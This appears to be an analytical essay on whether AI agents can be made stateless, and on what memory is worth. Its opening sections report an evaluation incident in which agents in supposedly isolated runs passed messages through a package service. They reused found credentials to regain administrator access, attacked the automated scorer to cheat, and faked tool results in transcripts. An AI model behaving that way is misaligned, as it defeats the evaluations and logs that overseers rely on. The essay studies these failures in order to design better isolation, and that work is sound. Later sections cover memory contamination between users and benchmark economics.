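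Evaluation runs resumed on the evening of 7 July, and about 19 hours later agents were leaving each other messages. The agent that founded the main board that night had no information about a smaller one that others had started a few hours earlier, and it discovered independently that the service could carry messages.

After the stored messages were erased, the new service still let one run leave text where another could find it. The research model behind most of the activity also still had a tendency, in its weights, to use improvised channels. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier boards existed, and says that training reinforced the use of such channels and probably made the idea more obvious.

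Leftovers also passed between different models. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running another internal model found keys and code that earlier runs had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. That model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next release, but had different final training.

By then, a real reset required an extensive clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They reinstalled compromised machines, began rebuilding a cluster of servers with its database and storage, and arranged to remove files from an outside company's platform. They later removed the package service from the research containers. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

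### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the independent investigation. The main finding in both is that runs meant to be separate had read and used each other's messages, but the two differ in several details.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main period covered | 7 to 13 July, with some earlier events | April to late July |
| Agents and messages | About 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files | No totals |
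| Main reason for the attack | To learn how the automated scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Hugging Face user credentials found on 10 July | Two working credentials | 14 credentials |
| Tampering with records | Faked tool results in about 7 per cent of transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |

The disagreement about motive is smaller than it looks. Wijk and colleagues had software label the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The software labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most agents had both interests. It marked the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

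The disagreement about records matters more, because people who rely on resets also rely on logs to reconstruct failures. The faked results that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they were in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Unless OpenAI had different records in mind, its statement is too strong. Either way, an operator who wants trustworthy logs should record actions from outside the container, where the agent cannot alter them.

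Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The finer details about motives and workstreams are therefore less certain. The existence of the channel is much more certain, because the investigators had the stored messages themselves. They also searched the transcripts for the action that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages. The results suggested that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although the transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of it because of gaps.

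### Isolation as an assumption

Testers often treat separate runs as independent evidence. The earlier estimate that 3,000 clean tests put a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent depends on the runs being independent. If runs can exchange information, 3,000 results may provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent results would.

The error can be very large. Suppose each of 1,000 runs has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a way to cheat. If the runs are isolated, about 10 will cheat. If they share a board, the chance that at least one run finds the method is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent, and the others can then copy it. The measured rate of cheating could rise from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent with no change in the model.

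Similarly, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, most of them soon after they learned of it. They may have acted alike partly because they shared weights and had similar tasks, which would make them behave similarly even without messages. But agents also copied specific discoveries, including credentials that one of them had found, and identical weights alone would not have given those to every run.

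OpenAI could have checked isolation on ordinary tasks and seen little wrong, because those tasks gave agents less reason to look for help. Only a small minority of its tens of thousands of runs used the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from this unsolved group. Agents were also more likely to take part when they had more time to reason.

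An assumption of isolation can persist even after someone in the organisation has seen direct evidence against it. An internal team saw message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June, after a security alert, responders linked unusual traffic to an evaluation that was using the package service as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages when the service failed in July.

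Ordinary products may be much less prone to such incidents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. In its later tests, the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But those tests measured break-ins, and an agent can leave a note in a shared folder without breaking into anything.

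### Contamination between users

Sessions can also affect each other when nobody is cheating or attacking. If a team shares one agent, something it saved for one member may reach another who has switched off their own memory feature. Jiang and colleagues mention this risk of accidental contamination between users alongside the deliberate attacks their design is meant to stop.

The simplest form is disclosure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues used invented users. They traced leaks between users to searches of a shared pool, which could return another person's entries. Giving each user a separate store blocked this route, as did filtering the pool by owner or checking who owned the results before the model received them.

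These checks need every entry to have an owner, and shared knowledge may not have one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that serves a research group. One scientist uses it for crystallography experiments, and it saves her preferred methods in a "playbook" for the whole group. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals her unpublished plans. A filter that checks whether the colleague may read the playbook would allow this, because everyone in the group may read it.

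An entry can also do harm without revealing a secret. Suppose an analyst tells a shared agent to leave refunds out of revenue, which is correct for her sales report. The agent saves "revenue excludes refunds". A month later, a colleague asks it for revenue for a report that has to include refunds, and gets the wrong total. To prevent this, the agent has to record the task the entry applies to as well as the person who supplied it.

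Getting more people to approve an entry would not necessarily help. In the shared version of their PerMIT design, Jiang and colleagues let approvals from different users accumulate until later users can rely on an entry without approving it themselves. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant an entry, but approval does not make an entry true. A whole sales department could approve the refund rule and make it available to colleagues for whom it is wrong.

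The office experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues also show that a shared store can cause harm without an attacker. In their invented workplaces, a human reviewer rated more than twice as many replies unsafe with memory as without it, though there were no attacks. That count includes mistakes other than mixing people up, so it does not measure how often contamination happens in ordinary offices.

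### Where resets work

Some systems do forget everything between tasks. Consider a service that marks students' programming exercises. For each submission, it proceeds as follows:

1. The operator's software starts a new container from a fixed image, a saved copy of all the files and programs that the task needs.
2. It copies in one student's program and the marking instructions.
3. The agent runs the program and writes a mark and comments. It has no network access and no shared folder.
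4. The software sends the result to the student's record, which no later marking task can read.
5. It destroys the container.

In the notation above, r_t equals r_0 at the start of every task, so the reply to one student cannot depend on an unpredictable detail in another student's work. This holds even if the agent tries to leave a message, provided that nothing leaves the container except the result. If the next task could read earlier results, those results would become a store.

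Even "read-only" access to a shared service can change what the service contains, because some package services save a copy of whatever a user requests. An operator who wants a clean reset should fill the package collection in advance and make sure that requests leave no trace visible to other runs.

OpenAI used a shared package service because its agents needed software, and the service could supply it reliably with little direct access to the internet. Without such a service, the operator has to predict what software each task will need and build it into the container image. If each task needs its own container, and each container takes 5 minutes to start and prepare, 10,000 tasks will use about 833 hours of machine time on setup alone. An agent that lacks a component may also have to abandon a task it could otherwise have finished.

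Resets can also destroy evidence. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets. An operator can avoid this loss by continuously sending logs to a separate system that agents cannot read.

OpenAI's new design goes part of the way towards disposable, sealed containers. High-risk research tasks must now run inside virtual machines, which isolate them more strongly from the host computer, and two independent sets of controls restrict network access. Some of these tasks can still use a shared service that supplies stored web content. It would be worth testing whether one run could leave anything there for another to read, since the package service was also supposed to be a safe substitute for direct access.

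### A checklist for one deployment

Before calling a system stateless, an operator has to say where one task ends and the next begins. The questions below apply to anything that carries over from one task to the next. The system is stateless between tasks if every answer is "no", or if a reset reliably undoes whatever caused each "yes" before the next task starts.

The example is an invented support assistant at a parcel company, with its memory feature off. Each conversation counts as one task. The software sends the model the customer's messages, the order record and any open ticket. The assistant can only issue a refund and add a note to the ticket.

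| Question | Parcel assistant |
|---|---|
| Does the software supply anything that an earlier task wrote, such as a history, note or summary? | Yes. It supplies the ticket, including the assistant's own notes. |
| Can the agent find anything that an earlier task left, including in file names, logs or caches? | No. It cannot search or open files. |
| Can one task change the facts or permissions that a later task depends on? | Yes. A refund changes the order record. |
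| Can anything that a task starts keep running after the task ends? | No. The assistant cannot run programs. |
| Can information from one user reach another user's task? | No. The software looks up each record by customer number. |
| Can use change the weights, instructions or settings without a new release? | No. Only developers can change them. |

Two answers are "yes", so the assistant has state even though its memory feature is off. The company could remove most of that state by moving the notes to a field that only staff can read. It should not reset the refunds, because the assistant might then pay the same customer twice. The only fact about each order that could still carry over from an earlier conversation is whether the assistant has refunded it. The assistant would still not be strictly stateless, but testers could try every test request on both a refunded and an unrefunded order.

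The "no" answers also need testing, because they describe what the company believes about its software. A tester could put a different random 12-digit number into each of 300 conversations and search the complete inputs of later conversations for those numbers. If 1 per cent of conversations leak their text into a later one, the chance of missing every leak is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Some of the 300 should contain requests that the assistant cannot fulfil, because OpenAI's agents used their board mostly for tasks that no model had solved.

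## How much usefulness is lost by forgetting?

The service that marks programming exercises can forget each student because no submission depends on another. Most companies would hesitate to make an assistant forget its customers or unfinished projects. If systems with memory do far more work for the same money, customers will prefer them, and few companies will wipe memory after every task unless required to.

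### A worker who cannot learn the job

Drexler used the example of a brilliant scientist who cannot form long-term memories to show that intelligence does not require learning on the job. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd asks whether anyone would employ a similar person. He compares a stateless model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare condition that leaves old knowledge and skills intact but prevents any new learning.

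Herd thinks a person with amnesia could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. But even in data entry, an ordinary worker learns to recognise common errors and needs to be told only once that two fields are easy to reverse. A worker with amnesia needs that warning in the instructions, along with every other special case. An agent without memory also has to solve the same problem each time it comes up, which takes computing time, and it may not succeed.

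Herd therefore expects agents that learn during use to have a large economic advantage. He gives no figure, and says memory's effects could range from minor to opening up new kinds of work. He also suspects that METR's tasks for measuring progress may need little memory. If so, a model's time horizon could overstate how well it would do in a job where each week's work builds on the last.

Products have moved in the direction Herd expected. OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in 2024, and soon after his 2025 post it gave ChatGPT better access to a user's other sessions. But a commenter on the post thought the older feature, a list of saved facts, had "never made much of a difference". Companies may add memory because customers like it, even if it improves the work only slightly.

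### A factor of two

One supporter of stateless microservices has guessed how large the advantage is. They compare two ways of running a country's defence with very capable AI. In one, isolated systems each handle a single step in making weapons, with human operators in charge and other models checking every action for betrayal. In the other, a single model with continuous memory improves itself and runs the factories and battles without people. Let B be the ratio between what the two achieve with equal resources:

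B = (output of the continuous system) / (output of the isolated systems)

If output is proportional to resources, the isolated side can keep up as long as it has at least B times its opponent's resources. That means it needs 60 per cent of the combined resources when B = 1.5, 67 per cent when B = 2, and 91 per cent when B = 10.

The supporter suspects, without offering data, that B is below 2, because improvements to any machine bring diminishing returns and breakthroughs such as nanotechnology need heavy investment before they bring benefits. The supporter also accepts that the scheme becomes unstable if B is very large, in which case people could only argue for pauses in AI development to gain time.

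Diminishing returns weaken the argument in one respect. If output grows with the square root of resources, an isolated side that is behind by a factor of 2 needs four times its opponent's resources to catch up. On the other hand, the continuous system in this comparison also modifies itself and works without human operators, so memory may account for only part of B.

The threshold is much lower for a business than for a country with more resources than its enemies. Customers may leave a company if a rival does 50 per cent more work for the same price (B = 1.5).

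### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Researchers can estimate the ratio for particular tasks by running the same model with and without memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) did this for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one example, a customer agrees with the agent on a partial refund but tells it not to pay yet. In a later session, the agent has to pay the refund without being told the amount again. Software checked that the agent could find the amount only in its memory.

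In the first set of experiments, agents without memory failed every task that depended on earlier sessions. With memory, they succeeded on 55 to 100 per cent of the simplest ones, depending on the domain and the type of memory. Two more capable models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored zero without memory when tested on customer support tasks. On tasks that did not depend on earlier sessions, agents without memory succeeded 83 to 100 per cent of the time.

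The zero results from the experiment's design, which removed every other source of the missing fact. A real customer could repeat the amount, or the company could keep it in the order record. The experiment shows what happens when nobody supplies the fact, and the loss from resets in practice depends on how often that happens.

Suppose a system with memory succeeds on 90 per cent of all tasks. A system without memory succeeds on 90 per cent of self-contained tasks and on none that need a fact from an earlier session. If d is the share of tasks that need such a fact, then

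B = 0.9 / (0.9 × (1 − d)) = 1 / (1 − d)

B is about 1.1 when d is 10 per cent, 2 when d is 50 per cent, and 10 when d is 90 per cent. On these assumptions, B is below 2 only if fewer than half of all tasks need something only memory can supply. That seems plausible for a translation service but very doubtful for a personal assistant. Mishra and Mishra designed their tasks so that half needed memory, so their study doesn't measure the share in real work.

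### Learning from experience

Memory can also make an agent better at tasks it could already attempt. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested this with six series of related tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, so an agent that remembers which are which can save queries later. Partway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

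Each system worked through the series with its memory intact, and also attempted every task as if it were the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement memory had delivered:

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

The best result was a gain of 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The effect on B depends on the system's score without memory. A score of 50 out of 100 would rise to about 63, making B 1.25, while a score of 20 would rise to about 40, making B about 2.

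Gains also varied widely between tasks. The best system clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting and finding free radio channels, but gained very little in poker, work on an unfamiliar codebase, or a set of epidemiological studies. Experts had checked that all six series of tasks rewarded experience, so experience may help less in ordinary work. But each series had only tens of tasks, and an agent that spent a year in one office would have much more to learn.

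*MemGuard* (2026) reports that in its tests on web tasks, agents with and without memory performed similarly at first, but the gap widened as they completed more tasks. A short trial could therefore underestimate what a company would lose by resetting its agents.

Most other comparisons also favour memory, but by very different margins. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that every type of memory added 9 to 12 successes per 100 simulated household tasks. All five market agents in *LiveMACE* (2026) had smaller extreme losses with memory. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), an agent won three of ten strategy games without stored material and six of ten with saved skills, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

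A large ratio does not always mean a useful system. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), agents scored 0.006 out of 1 without memory and between 0.125 and 0.143 with memory, depending on how they searched stored records. The ratio B is above 20 here, but the scores are too low to rely on the agents with or without memory.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Some agents would do better if their memory were erased. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a long series of ARC-AGI puzzles, which require the solver to work out a rule from examples. The agent could inspect, revise and delete its own notes. The table shows its accuracy with four different models, and the last two columns give the ratio of its accuracy with memory to its accuracy without.

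| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps | Ratio at peak | Ratio after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 1.43 | 0.64 |

Memory helped all four models at first, though the strongest one gained least. By step 400, two of them were doing worse than they would have without memory. The peak results probably overstate the benefit of memory a little, since the best point on an uneven curve is partly due to luck.

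The researchers traced much of the damage to repeated rewriting. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it revise its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it could solve only about half of them. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

In a separate test, GPT-5.4 reached 77 per cent accuracy when it kept the raw records and 43 per cent when it continually rewrote its lessons. In household tasks, raw records raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 54 to 90 per cent. These results support keeping memory in a simpler form more than they support wiping it. But raw records grow with every task, so a system that runs long enough will have to condense or discard some of them.

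An occasional reset could still help. After 400 steps, erasing DeepSeek V4 Pro's notes would have brought it back from 18 to about 28 per cent. Restoring the notes from its best period would have brought it to about 40 per cent, if the developer had saved a copy and could identify it.

Memory can also hurt performance within a long task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models with and without an added memory scaffold and found that it helped none of them. The paper counts six as worse off and four as unaffected, although two of the six lost only 0.03 points, the same as one of the four. A system that wiped its memory between tasks could still use such a scratchpad during a task, so the result is more relevant to how to design memory than to whether to reset it.

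*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would apply a newly learned rule after a distraction. Two of three agents with added memory scored slightly higher overall than the plain models they used. The third scored slightly lower overall, and its score on following a new procedure fell from 51 to 27 per cent. These were short exercises with older models. The plain models could also still see the earlier conversation, so the test measured the value of extra memory software, not the usefulness lost in a reset.

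An agent may also fail to use the right fact even when it is stored. Mishra and Mishra found that when facts had changed over time, a system that searched old records often retrieved the old and new values together. The new value was among the results in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Fact lists and summaries that replaced old values worked better.

Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes remembered the refund correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because its only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. The test counted this as a failure, though a shop owner might welcome it. Some of the failures that make memory look less useful in such tests may therefore be reasonable caution.

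### What it costs to resend a history

Companies might reset their systems to save money if memory were expensive to run. The cost depends heavily on caching. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read text from a prompt cache, which is 5 per cent of the ordinary input price of $4. Writing text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens for a five-minute entry and $8 for a one-hour entry.

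Suppose a system sends the same 100,000-token history with each of 50 calls. The table leaves out new messages and the model's replies, which cost extra in every case.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 5 million tokens at $4 per million | $20.00 |
| Five-minute cache, available for every later call | One write at $0.50 and 49 reads at $0.02 | $1.48 |
| One-hour cache, available for every later call | One write at $0.80 and 49 reads at $0.02 | $1.78 |
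| Five-minute cache that expires before every call | 50 writes at $0.50 | $25.00 |

Caching cuts the cost by about 93 per cent if calls come close together, but it costs more than ordinary resending if every entry expires before the system can use it. Someone who returns to an assistant once a day would not benefit from either kind of cache.

A history that starts empty costs less. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 100,000 tokens on the fiftieth call, and the system sends 2.55 million tokens in total, which costs $10.20 without caching. If the cache holds each part from one call to the next, the system writes 100,000 tokens to the cache and reads 2.45 million from it, for about $0.99.

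Keeping the history costs $1.48 for 50 calls, or about 3 cents each, which is a weak reason to wipe it. Three minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, spent repeating the lost information, would cost $1.50 and cancel the saving from all 50 calls.

A company that serves millions of users would still care about the difference in cost. Mishra and Mishra found that resending the full history cost 2.7 times as much per session as having no memory, while a list of facts cost only 1.4 times as much. But more elaborate memory can cost more than keeping the full history. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, keeping the full history with Gemini 3 Flash cost $7.60 per run and produced a gain of 16.4 per cent. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, cost $62.80 with GPT-5.4 and produced a gain of 8.6 per cent.

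### Work that loses little from a reset

A reset reduces usefulness least when the request can contain everything the system needs. The table lists five kinds of work, from least to most affected.

| Work | What a reset loses | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages into fixed categories | Familiarity with recurring odd cases | Written rules that developers update |
| Translating unrelated documents | The choice of terms in earlier translations | An approved glossary |
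| Reviewing a single contract | Comparisons with earlier contracts | The company's standard contract, sent with the request |
| Maintaining a program for months | Past decisions, failed attempts and the reasons for them | Detailed project records, which are themselves a store |
| Acting as a personal assistant | What the user has said before | The user repeating it |

Forgetting can be an advantage in classification. If a system sorts job applications, an applicant's result should not depend on who applied earlier. A stateless classifier gives identical applications the same probabilities in whatever order they arrive.

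Herd's point about data entry still applies to the first three rows, because even simple work has special cases that a person would learn. But developers can collect those cases and add them to the fixed instructions in the next release, as Drexler suggested for self-driving cars. In the database test, a developer could write down which prices are in cents, and every fresh copy of the agent would start with that information. Someone would have to update the instructions after each change to the database, and maintaining them becomes impractical when every customer or project needs a different set.

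The last two rows are harder because most of what the system needs comes from earlier work. A programming agent that starts each day with an empty memory has to read the project's records or repeat its investigation, and a personal assistant has to ask its user the same questions again. A company unsure which row fits its work could run a sample of real tasks with and without resetting the system's memory, as Asawa and colleagues did, and also count how often staff had to supply something the reset system had forgotten.
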